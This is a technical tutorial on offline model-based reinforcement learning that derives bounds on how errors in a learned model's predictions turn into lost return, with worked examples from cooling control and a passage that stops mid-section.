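# Planning in a Model Learned from Fixed Data: Worst-Case Loss and Safe Policy Improvement

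## Learning a policy from recorded data alone

Offline reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that chooses a system's actions using a fixed record of its past behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, observes what follows and adjusts. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) defines the offline setting as one in which the program learns only from previously collected interactions and cannot query the environment for more. An obvious approach is to fit a predictive model to the record and search for the policy, the rule for choosing actions, that scores best in the model. Because any model fitted to limited data is wrong somewhere, the search can end at a policy that scores well only because of the model's errors.

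Data-centre cooling is a typical case. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) aimed to cut the energy used by air-cooling units in a commercial data centre in China. For one server room, they had about 20 months of logs, roughly 180,000 records at five-minute intervals, all produced by the hand-tuned controllers that already ran the units. The logs therefore held little information about how the room responds to settings those controllers avoided. The team could not test half-trained controllers in the room because the operator tolerates no overheating, and a faithful simulator would have been costly and probably impractical to build.

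The new policy lowered cooling energy, relative to the energy the servers used, by 14 to 21%, and the team saw no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation. This is good evidence that logs alone can be enough to improve a working controller, but it doesn't show how well planning works without safeguards, because the method penalised actions that strayed from the logged ones. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) also worked from logs alone, in coal-fired power stations, where a bad control policy could be disastrous. They fitted a simulator to the logs, trained a policy partly inside it and deployed the result in four plants, but they too used safeguards, filtering out or penalising the simulator's less reliable predictions.

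### The decision problem

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the server room, the state is mostly sensor readings, the action is a set of fan speeds and valve openings, and the reward falls as the fans draw more power or the air gets too warm. Control engineers often write the same problem with costs to minimise, where a cost is a reward with its sign reversed.

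A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t:

J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The return depends on where a policy spends its time. The occupancy distribution d_π(s,a) records how often π visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

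d_π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1−γ makes the values sum to one, and the return is then the average reward under d_π divided by 1−γ. The logging distribution ν(s,a) is how often each pair occurs in the process that produced the log. The coverage ratio of π is the largest value of d_π(s,a)/ν(s,a) over all pairs. A ratio near 1 means the log is a fair sample of what π would encounter. The ratio is infinite if π visits a pair that the logging process never produces. Researchers call the mismatch between d_π and ν distribution shift.

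The sub-optimality of the learned policy π̂ is J(π⋆) − J(π̂), where π⋆ is the best policy and J is a policy's return in the real environment, not in the learned model.

### Fitting a model and planning in it

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the basic procedure "Batch". It draws m state-action pairs from ν and observes the next state after each. From a class of models, it then picks the model P̂ that best fits these transitions. Finally, it solves the control problem as though P̂ were the true dynamics and returns the policy π̂. The reward function is known, so only the dynamics need to be learned.

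With a handful of states, fitting is counting. If the log contains N(s,a) records of action a in state s, and N(s,a,s′) of them led to s′, then

P̂(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a)

In an invented example, a room is either cool or warm. Each step earns a reward of 1 in the cool state and 0 in the warm state. When the room is cool, the fan always runs on low, and the room warms up with probability 0.1 per step. When it is warm, the controller can choose low, which leaves the reward unchanged, or high, which reduces it by 0.2. The log has 1,000 records, 898 of them from the cool state. In the warm state, the old controller chose high 100 times, and the room cooled 80 times. It chose low twice, and the room cooled both times. Suppose that the true chance of cooling on low is only 0.3 and that every other estimate is exact. The probability of two coolings out of two on low is then 0.09, which is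 low but plausible.

Planning in P̂ means finding, for each state, the best return V̂(s) that any policy can collect from there in the model. These values satisfy

V̂(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) V̂(s′) ]

and a computer can solve the equations by starting from a guess and substituting repeatedly. The policy π̂ takes the maximising action in each state. With γ = 0.9 and a warm room at the start, the two choices compare as follows.

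| Fan setting when warm | Records | Cooling probability in P̂ | True cooling probability | Return in the model | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.49 | 7.49 |
| Low | 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 8.26 | 5.87 |

So planning selects low, and the sub-optimality is 1.62, about 22% of what the old controller's usual choice would have earned. The new policy has a dangerously high coverage ratio. Low in a warm room makes up 0.2% of the records but 41% of the policy's occupancy in the real room, a ratio of about 207. Someone with only the log could not calculate this ratio, because it depends on the true chance of cooling on low. They could still use the occupancy that the model predicts, about 17%, which gives a ratio of about 87. The policy that always picks high when warm has a ratio of about 2.1.

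Counting fails when states are continuous, because no exact state recurs. The usual replacement is to choose a family of distributions with adjustable parameters and fit it by maximum likelihood, which means setting the parameters to make the recorded next states as probable as possible. Counting is the same principle applied to a table. A common choice is a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on the current state and action. When the mean is a linear function and the variance is fixed, maximum likelihood reduces to linear regression.

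Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, used a neural-network version. They trained 25 networks on data from about 18,000 past experiments on DIII-D, a fusion device in San Diego. Each network predicted the mean and variance of the plasma's state 20 milliseconds ahead, with the mean fitted first by squared error and the variance then fitted by likelihood. They drew one network at random for each simulated experiment and trained a policy on the simulations with no explicit penalty for uncertainty. Drawing from 25 networks still gives some protection, because a policy that exploits an error peculiar to one network gains little from the other 24. On the real machine, the policy responded to changes in its target but kept a steady offset from it. The team attributes much of the offset to the sensors, whose real-time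 readings were noisier than the smoothed data used to train the model, so the offset can't be attributed to errors in the learned dynamics alone.

Planning without safeguards has a narrower meaning. Let Ĵ(π) be the return of π in the learned model. Planning without safeguards chooses

π̂ = argmax_π Ĵ(π)

and makes no allowance for the possibility that Ĵ(π) differs from J(π). It does not penalise poorly recorded actions or keep the new policy near the old one, and it does not check the plan against other models that fit the data. The fitting itself may be as careful as anyone likes. What matters is that the planner gives a prediction based on two records the same standing as one based on a hundred. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use nearly the same phrase, planning "without any safeguards against model inaccuracy", and warn that it leads to "model exploitation", in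 which the planner profits from the model's mistakes.

### Measuring model error

The measure of model error used from here on is the L1 distance between the true and the predicted distribution of the next state:

‖P(·|s,a) − P̂(·|s,a)‖₁ = Σ_s′ |P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)|

For low fan in the warm room, the true probabilities of cool and warm are 0.3 and 0.7, and the predicted ones are 1 and 0. The L1 distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a possible 2. Some papers instead use total variation distance, which is half of that, 0.7. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

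Averaging the L1 distance over ν gives a single error figure for the whole model. In the example, only one pair has any error and it makes up 0.2% of the log, so the average is 0.0028. Planning in the model loses a fifth of the return even though this average error is so small. The next section derives Ross and Bagnell's bound, which relates the average error to the lost return through the coverage ratio.

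Nobody can compute the L1 distance from recorded data, because each record contains only one next state, not the distribution it was drawn from. Ross and Bagnell therefore also work with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected value of log P(s′|s,a) − log P̂(s′|s,a) when s′ comes from the true dynamics. The first term does not depend on the model, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the likelihood. The average L1 error is at most the square root of twice the average divergence, so a good enough maximum-likelihood fit also guarantees a small average L1 error under ν.

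The class of models determines whether a good fit is possible. In the realisable case, the true dynamics P belong to the class; in the agnostic case, they may not. A full table of probabilities for the two-state room is realisable if "cool" and "warm" capture everything relevant, but a linear model of a non-linear system is not. In a subtler example, Ross and Bagnell delayed the controls of a simulated helicopter by one time step. The next state then depended on an earlier command, so no model based only on the current state could be right.

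More data has different effects in the realisable and agnostic cases. Ross and Bagnell split the average prediction error into a modelling error, which is the error of the best model in the class, and a generalisation error, which comes from having only m records. The generalisation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so four times the data halves it. The modelling error is zero in the realisable case but generally positive in the agnostic case, where more data from ν does not remove it. Planning can still fail in the realisable case if the sample is small, as it did in the two-state room.

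### What control engineers do instead

Fitting dynamics to data to design a controller is much older than offline reinforcement learning. Control engineers call the fitting step system identification, and *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) dates its modern form in their field to 1965. Until the late 1980s, engineers usually identified a model by the best available technique and then designed the controller as if the model were the true system. They called this the certainty equivalence principle, and it is the same as planning in a learned model without safeguards.

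Engineers gave up the habit partly because they came to accept that their models were approximations, and that the quality of an approximation depends on its use. Gevers gives the example of a system whose output decays by itself when the input stops, and a model of it whose output never decays. Without feedback, the model describes the system very badly, but under strong feedback the two behave almost identically, so the model is good for designing a strong feedback controller. The data should therefore show the system as it behaves under the controller that will eventually run it, but that controller does not exist yet because its design depends on the model.

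Engineers dealt with the circularity by iterating. As Ross and Bagnell describe the practice, engineers collect a first batch of data, fit a model, design a controller and test it on the real system. If it performs badly, they gather more data where the model needs improving, and repeat the process until the controller is good enough. This process is not guaranteed in general to reach the best controller, and Gevers notes that it need not even settle on a stable one, but industry adopted it quickly.

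Gevers reports a simulation that shows how much the conditions of data collection matter. The task was to estimate, with 95% confidence, how strongly a simple controller could react to errors before the system became unstable. The true limit was 2.2. Over 100 trials, the estimate averaged 1.36 when the 1,000 data points came from the system running without feedback, and 2.04 when they came from the same system under feedback with the same output variance. The model had the correct structure in both cases.

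With a fixed batch, the learner cannot choose the inputs. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) treats input design as particularly critical, since the inputs must provoke all the behaviour that the model has to capture. In a log, someone else has already chosen the inputs for other reasons, usually to keep a plant running smoothly. The learner also cannot test π̂ and collect data in the badly modelled regions it reaches. With online testing, the designer of the two-state room's controller would discover the mistake within a few dozen warm spells on low fan, but offline the designer cannot observe any such spells before deploying the policy.

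### Two different aims

A policy learned from recorded data can be judged against two goals. The first is to come close to the best policy, so that the sub-optimality J(π⋆) − J(π̂) is small. The second is to avoid falling below the policy already in use, called the baseline π_b, which is usually the one that produced the log. This means that, with high probability, J(π̂) should be no lower than J(π_b) minus a small tolerance. Later sections define this second goal precisely as safe policy improvement.

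Coming close to the best policy and improving on the baseline are separate aims, and reaching one does not guarantee the other. If the best policy earns 100 and the baseline 95, a new policy that earns 92 is within 8% of the best but worse than the baseline. If the baseline earns 40, a new policy that earns 45 is an improvement but still far below the best. An operator responsible for a power station will be very concerned about the first outcome but may be content with the second.

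The aims also require different data. A log produced by the baseline covers the baseline's own behaviour, so there is a well-recorded policy to compare with or fall back on. The best policy may depend on states and actions that are missing from the log, in which case its quality can't be determined from the data. Kidambi and colleagues therefore give separate guarantees for their method, which guards against model error. With enough data and a good enough planner, the method's possible shortfall against the logging policy shrinks towards zero, but its possible shortfall against the best policy keeps an extra term. This term depends on how soon the best policy would reach states and actions that the data leave unknown.

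## How prediction error becomes lost return

In the two-state room, the model's average error under the logging distribution was 0.0028, yet planning in the model lost 22% of the return. The argument connecting these quantities first bounds the error in a model's estimate of one fixed policy's return. It then compares two policies using the model. Finally, it replaces the error along the policies' own paths, which nobody can measure in advance, with the average error in the log.

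### The simulation lemma

Researchers call the limit for a single policy the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). The derivation below follows the later form that Ross and Bagnell use, restated for rewards.

Let V^π(s) be the real return of policy π when it starts in state s, and V̂^π(s) its return in the learned model. Each equals the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state:

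V^π(s) = E_a[ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) ]

V̂^π(s) = E_a[ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) V̂^π(s′) ]

Here E_a is the average over the actions that π takes in s. The rewards are the same in both lines, so they cancel when one line is subtracted from the other:

V^π(s) − V̂^π(s) = γ E_a[ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) − Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) V̂^π(s′) ]

The dynamics and the values both differ between the two sums. Adding and subtracting Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V̂^π(s′) separates the two differences:

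V^π(s) − V̂^π(s) = γ E_a[ g(s,a) ] + γ E_a[ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) (V^π(s′) − V̂^π(s′)) ]

g(s,a) = Σ_s′ (P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)) V̂^π(s′)

The quantity g(s,a) is the one-step error. It is the change in predicted future return when the real environment, instead of the model, picks the next state once. The remaining term is the original gap again, one step later, at a state that the policy reaches in the real environment. Substituting the equation into itself over and over turns the gap into a discounted sum of one-step errors:

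J(π) − Ĵ(π) = Σ_t γ^(t+1) E[ g(s_t,a_t) ] = γ/(1−γ) · Σ_s,a d_π(s,a) g(s,a)

Everything so far is exact. In the two-state room, the model is wrong only about running the fan on low when the room is warm. It predicts that the room will certainly cool, but the true chance is 0.3. In the model, the cool state is worth 9.17 and the warm state 8.26, so the one-step error is −0.7 × 0.92 = −0.64. The policy that picks low spends 41% of its occupancy on that state-action pair. With unrounded values, 9 × 0.41 × (−0.64) comes to −2.39, which is exactly the real return of 5.87 minus the predicted 8.26.

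An equally exact version takes the occupancy from the model and the values from the real environment. Jamieson uses it in lectures on the procedure "estimate P, then plan". In the room, the model's occupancy for low fan is only 17%, but the real values of the two states differ by 2.17, and the product is again −2.39. Someone who has only the log can calculate the values in the earlier version and the occupancy in this one. They can't calculate the whole sum in either version, because both contain P.

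The lemma's inequality comes from limiting the size of g. Write Δ(s,a) for the L1 model error at a pair. The differences P − P̂ sum to zero over the next states, so subtracting the same constant from every V̂^π(s′) leaves g unchanged. If the constant lies midway between the highest and lowest values, no value is further from it than half their spread. Hence |g(s,a)| is at most half the spread times Δ(s,a). If R is the reward range, the largest possible reward minus the smallest, the spread is at most R/(1−γ). This gives

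|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ½ H Σ_s,a d_π(s,a) Δ(s,a), with H = γR/(1−γ)²

The factor 1/(1−γ)² combines two effects. A single wrong step can put the policy in a state where it loses all later reward, which contributes one factor of 1/(1−γ). The policy can also meet a misjudged state-action pair repeatedly, and adding up the losses over all steps contributes the other. Each factor is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in a learned reward function are much less serious. They change the reward collected at each step but not the states the policy visits, so the resulting loss has only one factor of 1/(1−γ).

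Kearns and Singh proved their original version for an algorithm that explores an unknown environment. They required every transition probability in the model to be within α of the true one. They then followed a policy for T steps, with T large enough that later rewards hardly matter (about 46 steps for γ = 0.9, rewards up to 1 and a tolerance of 0.1). The probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities, and an error of α can be large relative to the probability of a rare transition. So they set aside all paths containing a transition rarer than about √α, and showed that these contribute little to the expected return and that the model gives the other paths nearly the right probabilities. The α they needed shrinks as the inverse square of the number of states. The later form does not contain the number of states, and it weights each error by how often the policy reaches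 the state and action where it occurs.

### Comparing two policies through the model

The planner picks π̂ because of its return in the model, so a comparison with another policy π′ has to pass through the model too. Adding and subtracting both predicted returns gives

J(π′) − J(π̂) = [J(π′) − Ĵ(π′)] + [Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is the planning error, which is how much better π′ does than π̂ inside the model. It is zero or negative if the planner finds the model's best policy. The outer brackets are the errors in the model's predicted returns for π′ and π̂, and the simulation lemma bounds each one. Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, describe the argument as the lemma applied twice.

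In the room, let π′ be the policy that picks high when warm. The model is right about every pair π′ visits, so its misjudgement of π′ is zero. The planning error is 7.49 − 8.26, about −0.76, and the model overrates π̂ by 2.39. These add up to the loss of 1.62, apart from rounding. The overestimate had to exceed 0.76, the margin by which π̂ looked better in the model, to cause a loss.

With the lemma in place of the outer brackets, the loss is at most the planning error plus

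½ H Σ_s,a (d_π̂(s,a) + d_π′(s,a)) Δ(s,a)

Ross and Bagnell warn that this is not yet a useful guarantee. The fitting procedure minimises error under ν, and it may settle on a model whose error along the policies' paths is close to the maximum of 2. The last step is therefore to rewrite each policy's average error as an average over ν. Multiplying and dividing by ν(s,a) gives

Σ_s,a d_π(s,a) Δ(s,a) = Σ_s,a [d_π(s,a)/ν(s,a)] ν(s,a) Δ(s,a) ≤ c(π) ε

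where c(π) is the coverage ratio and ε = Σ_s,a ν(s,a) Δ(s,a) is the average model error in the log. The inequality holds because Δ is never negative and no ratio d_π/ν exceeds c(π). Ross and Bagnell's Theorem 3.1 follows:

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ [Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π̂)] + ½ (c(π̂) + c(π′)) H ε

The theorem holds for any comparison policy π′. Setting π′ = π⋆ bounds the sub-optimality of π̂, and setting π′ = π_b bounds its shortfall against the baseline. If ν is exactly the baseline's occupancy, c(π_b) is 1. The other ratio, c(π̂), is unknown until planning has produced π̂. The same paper gives an iterative algorithm whose bound does not contain c(π̂).

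### What the bound amounts to in numbers

Suppose the rewards span a range of 1, the average error ε is 0.01, and π̂ is the best policy in the model, so the planning error is zero. With γ = 0.9, H is 0.9/0.01 = 90, and the best and worst conceivable returns differ by 10.

| γ | c(π̂) | c(π′) | Bound on the loss | Span of possible returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 9.45 | 10 |
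| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 100 |

When both policies stay where the log is representative, the possible loss is 9% of the span. If only π̂'s ratio rises to 20, the possible loss is nearly the whole span, even though the model and its average error are unchanged.

A ratio of 20 does this because the model's errors can be concentrated in a small part of the log. A model with ε = 0.01 might be perfect on 99.5% of the log and completely wrong, with an error of 2, on the other 0.5%. A policy with a ratio of 20 can spend 10% of its occupancy on those badly modelled pairs. The policy's average error is then 0.2, and H × 0.2 / 2 = 9. The remaining 0.45 comes from π′.

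The longer horizon is just as damaging. As a fraction of the span, the bound is the average of the two ratios times γε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 99% even with perfect coverage. To bring it back to 9%, the average error would have to fall from 0.01 to about 0.0009.

### Bounding the error with losses that data can estimate

Since the log does not reveal ε, Ross and Bagnell's Lemma 3.1 replaces it with losses that a fitting procedure can minimise. The KL limit mentioned earlier follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result by which the L1 distance at a single pair is at most √(2·KL). The square root is a concave function, so the average of the roots is at most the root of the average:

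ε ≤ √(2 ε_KL)

where ε_KL is the average divergence under ν. To guarantee ε ≤ 0.01 by this route, the average divergence must be no more than 0.00005. Halving the guaranteed error takes a quarter of the divergence.

The two-state room shows two weaknesses of the KL route. First, the model gives zero probability to the room staying warm on low fan, when the true probability is 70%, so the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless. A common repair is to add one imaginary record of each outcome, which lowers the predicted chance of cooling from 1 to 0.75 and makes the divergence 0.45 and the L1 error 0.9. Pinsker's inequality bounds that error by 0.94, which is quite close. Second, the bound becomes loose when averaged over the log, because this pair makes up only 0.2% of it. If every other estimate stays exact, ε is 0.0018, while the root of twice the average divergence is 0.042, more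 than 20 times as large. The KL route is weakest when the errors are in rarely logged pairs, which are the ones a planner can exploit.

For models that predict a single next state, Lemma 3.1 uses classification loss, the probability ε_cls that the predicted state is wrong. If the real environment reaches the predicted state with probability q, that state contributes 1 − q to the L1 distance, and the other states together contribute another 1 − q. So ε = 2ε_cls exactly, with no square root. The room's original model predicts "cool" for low fan and is wrong 70% of the time, so its error is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, as found earlier. If training minimises a substitute that is never smaller than the classification loss, such as the hinge loss, ε is at most twice that substitute.

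Ross and Bagnell's supplement adds a result for continuous states with Gaussian noise of known size. In one dimension, the L1 error is at most √(2/π), about 0.8, times the error in the predicted mean divided by the noise's standard deviation. If a model's mean temperature prediction is off by 0.1 degrees and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree, the L1 error is at most 0.08. If the standard deviation is 0.1 degrees, the limit is 0.8. The L1 distance can therefore be large for a tiny error in a nearly noiseless system, even if the predicted and actual temperatures are equally good for the equipment. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) recommends distances that account for how far apart the states are, such as the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far.

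Corollary 3.1 then puts the sum of the modelling error ε_mdl and the generalisation error ε_gen in place of ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m records,

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ [Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π̂)] + ½ (c(π̂) + c(π′)) H (ε_mdl + ε_gen(m,δ))

If the fitting procedure is consistent, meaning that it approaches the best model in the class as data accumulate, ε_gen goes to zero. In the earlier case with a ratio of 20, suppose that the error of 0.01 consists of 0.006 modelling error and 0.004 generalisation error. Four times the data would typically halve the generalisation error and lower the bound from 9.45 to 7.56, if the ratios stayed the same. Unlimited data would lower it only to 5.67. The coverage ratios multiply both kinds of error, so a slightly wrong model class can lead to a large loss of return even with unlimited data. The ratio of π̂ may also change as data are added, since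 a new model can lead to a different policy.

### In what sense the bound is tight

Ross and Bagnell call their bound tight and support this with an example in which it comes arbitrarily close to the true loss. The example has three states, called home, ledge and pit here. The policy starts at home, where every step carries a small penalty. One action leads home from either home or the ledge. The other leads from home to the ledge and, once there, stays on the ledge with no penalty but a small chance of falling into the pit. The pit is inescapable and carries a large penalty. The learned model is correct except that it assigns zero probability to falling, so the planner chooses to go to the ledge and stay there.

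Suppose γ = 0.9 and the chance of falling is 10% at each step. The reward is −0.01 at home and for going home from the ledge, and −1 in the pit. The planned policy's return is then 4.17 lower than the best policy's. The logging policy acts at random at home and stays on the ledge with a small probability α. The table shows the effect of shrinking α.

| Chance α of staying on the ledge in the log | Average error ε | c(π̂) | Bound on the loss | Actual loss |
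|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0064 | 15 | 4.48 | 4.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.00062 | 152 | 4.20 | 4.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.000062 | 1,526 | 4.18 | 4.17 |

Each time staying becomes ten times rarer in the log, the average error falls about tenfold and the coverage ratio rises about tenfold, so their product and the loss hardly change. A low average error on the log, however low, therefore does not by itself guarantee a small loss. The example also shows that the formula cannot be improved by a constant factor in general without using more information about the problem.

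A bound that is tight in this sense can still greatly overestimate the loss in an ordinary problem. In the two-state room, the rewards range over 1.2, so H is 108 and no two returns can differ by more than 12. Theorem 3.1 gives a limit of 30.8, but the actual loss is 1.62. Almost all of the excess comes from one step of the proof, which allows the values of two states to differ by the full 12. The model's values for the cool and warm rooms differ by only 0.92. Mistaking one for the other loses little return, because the room soon changes state again. In the ledge example, by contrast, the model's values for the ledge and the pit are as far apart as the rewards permit.

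Vemula and colleagues criticise the L1 step for this reason and give an example where it favours the wrong model. In their example, only the action in one state matters much, and the model class contains two models. The first is wrong everywhere except in that state, and the second is wrong only in that state. The second has the lower prediction error, but planning in it leads to the wrong action in that state. They propose instead fitting the model so that its predicted next states have the right value, and they derive tighter bounds than Ross and Bagnell's for algorithms that do this.

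Dann and colleagues make a similar argument using the example of a television showing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static predicts the next observation badly but can still estimate every policy's return perfectly. They propose training the model to reduce its error on the policy whose return it estimates least accurately. Part of their method chooses which new data to collect, so that part can't be used with a fixed log.

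### Using the largest error instead of the average

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, analyse planning without safeguards under the name "solving the simulator". They assume that the planner has an error function e(s,a) that is at least as large as the model error at every pair. In the notation used here, their Theorem 8 is

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ H · max_s,a e(s,a)

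Petrik and colleagues' formula has 2γR_max/(1−γ)² in place of H because their rewards run from −R_max to R_max, a range of 2R_max. Their proof and Ross and Bagnell's both reach the average error under each policy's occupancy and differ only in the last step. Ross and Bagnell change the averaging distribution to ν, which brings the coverage ratios into the bound, whereas Petrik and colleagues bound each average by the largest error.

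The practical advantage is that an operator can calculate e(s,a) from the log but cannot calculate c(π̂). For a table of counts, Petrik and colleagues give a formula in which e(s,a) is proportional to 1/√N(s,a). For the two-state room at 95% confidence, the formula gives 0.11 for the cool room, with 898 records, 0.33 for high fan when warm, with 100, and 2.34 for low fan when warm, with two. An L1 distance cannot exceed 2, so the value of 2.34 places no limit on the error.

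A pair with no records is in the same position. Its true next-state distribution could be anything, including one that has no overlap with the prediction, so the only valid limit on the error is 2. With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, Theorem 8 then allows a loss of 180, although returns span only 10. A single such pair is enough to make the bound this large, even if the model is accurate everywhere else and no sensible policy would go near that pair. In this setting, the bound is smaller than the span of returns only if the largest error is below (1−γ)/γ, or about 0.11.

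Theorem 3.1 is less sensitive to gaps in the log, because a state-action pair that neither policy visits adds nothing to either coverage ratio. But if π̂ visits a pair missing from the log, c(π̂) is infinite and this bound also gives no guarantee.

Part of the figure of 180 is an artefact of the usual simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that when the error is as large as ε at every state, the standard derivation lets the model misplace a further ε/2 of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They track the overlap between the real and predicted state distributions instead. At least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap survives each step, and for rewards between 0 and 1 this leads to

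|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε/2))

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit for one policy is 0.43, compared with 0.45 from the usual lemma. With ε = 2, it is 9, compared with 90 from the lemma. Lobel and Parr use an example to prove that no smaller limit is possible. In their example, the real environment gives a reward of 1 forever, while in the model the reward has an ε/2 chance at each step of dropping permanently to zero.

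This does not contradict the tightness of Ross and Bagnell's bound, because Lobel and Parr's ε is an upper bound on the error at every state, while the derivation above weights the error at each state-action pair by the policy's occupancy. A policy no longer encounters the error once it has entered the zero-reward state, and the occupancy average accounts for this.

Even with the sharper lemma, a guarantee based on the largest prediction error can be uninformative. Comparing two policies doubles the limit, so a single state-action pair missing from the data raises the bound on the loss to 18, when the largest possible loss is 10. The actual loss can also be large. Suppose a known action leads to a reward of 0.99 at every later step, and the model predicts a reward of 1 at every later step for an untried action. The planner will choose the untried action, and if that action really leads to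 zero reward forever, it will lose 8.9 of the possible 10.

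## When the data miss part of the environment

Theorem 3.1 multiplies the average model error by two coverage ratios, c(π′) for the comparison policy and c(π̂) for the policy the planner chose. They enter the formula in the same way, but Ross and Bagnell call them qualitatively different. c(π′) measures how well the data show what a good policy does, while c(π̂) measures how well they show what the planner's chosen policy does, and nobody collecting the data can know that choice in advance.

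### What each ratio asks of the data

Ross and Bagnell consider the ratio c(π′) unavoidable, since no method can be expected to match a policy that spends its time where the log has hardly any records. But the theorem holds for every π′ at once, so an analyst can limit the effect of a large ratio by choosing the comparison that gives the strongest guarantee. Suppose Hε is 1, the best policy has a return of 100 and a ratio of 50, and a second policy has a return of 97 and a ratio of 2. Half the ratio times Hε is 25 for the best policy and 1 for the second, so the guaranteed returns are 75 and 96 respectively, before any deduction for π̂. An operator can also lower c(π′) by adding records of a skilled controller at work.

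c(π̂) offers no such freedom, because the planner chooses π̂. A guarantee made before planning has to allow for the largest ratio of any policy the planner might return. Ross and Bagnell think this worst case is likely in practice, because when the model makes a rarely logged region look better than it is, the planner tends to choose policies that go there.

Single-policy coverage means that a good policy's ratio is limited, and all-policy coverage means that every policy's ratio is limited. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, place logs on a scale from expert data, which record only what the best policy does, to data that cover every state and action. They report that most offline methods without safeguards suit only data with this full coverage. Methods that penalise uncertainty, which a later section describes, can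 work with only single-policy coverage.

### A planner that picks the unlogged action

The theorem is uninformative when c(π̂) is infinite, but π̂ is not necessarily a bad policy. We need an example to show that a policy is bad.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the start state has reward 0 and two actions, a and b. The log contains only action a, which leads to a state that gives reward 0.5 forever, for a return of 4.5. Action b actually leads to a state that gives reward 0 forever, but the model predicts one that gives reward 1 forever, for a return of 9. The planner picks b and gets a return of 0, losing the best policy's entire return of 4.5.

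This log is perfect by the usual measures. It covers the best policy with a ratio of 1. The model has no error on any logged pair, and ν gives no weight to b, so the average error ε is zero. But the planned policy puts 10% of its occupancy on b, so its own ratio is infinite. The bound then contains infinity times zero, which is undefined, and the proof fails at the step that divides by ν(s,a). These are expert data on Rashidinejad and colleagues' scale, and a program that copied the log would have had zero loss.

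Now change only the truth about b. The log, the model, the plan and the infinite ratio all stay the same.

| True reward after b | Real return of π̂ | Best return | Sub-optimality of π̂ | Change from always choosing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 | +4.5 |

A planner cannot use the log to tell these cases apart. In the first row, the loss comes from careless planning, since staying with *a* would have avoided it. In the last row, a cautious planner that stayed with *a* would lose 4.5. The next section covers losses of that kind.

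The loss in the first row is 0.5γ/(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. It is 49.5 at γ = 0.99 and 499.5 at γ = 0.999. The largest possible return also grows, so the loss as a share of that maximum only rises from 45% at γ = 0.9 towards 50%. Kidambi and colleagues cite Ross and Bagnell as showing that this kind of planning can be arbitrarily suboptimal. This is true if the horizon or the rewards can grow without limit. If both are fixed, the loss cannot exceed the reward range divided by 1−γ.

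Action b has no records, so counting gives 0/0 for its next-state probabilities. The planner still needs a number, which has to come from a convention or a neural network's extrapolation. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, set every next-state probability to zero for such actions, which in effect ends the process with no further reward. In the example, this makes b look worthless, and the planner correctly picks a. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the best policy stays the same, but the predicted returns become −5.5 for a and −1 for b, because the model predicts that the penalties stop after b. The planner then picks b, gets an actual return of −10, and again loses 4.5. Xiao and colleagues note that the choice of convention affects only a constant factor in their worst-case guarantee, but in a single problem it can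 determine which plan is chosen.

### Why maximising favours overestimates

Having one record of an action can do as much harm as having none. Suppose b leads to the state with reward 1 with probability 0.2 and to the state with reward 0 otherwise, so its true return is 1.8. The log contains b once and a any number of times. The planner already knows that each end state leads only back to itself.

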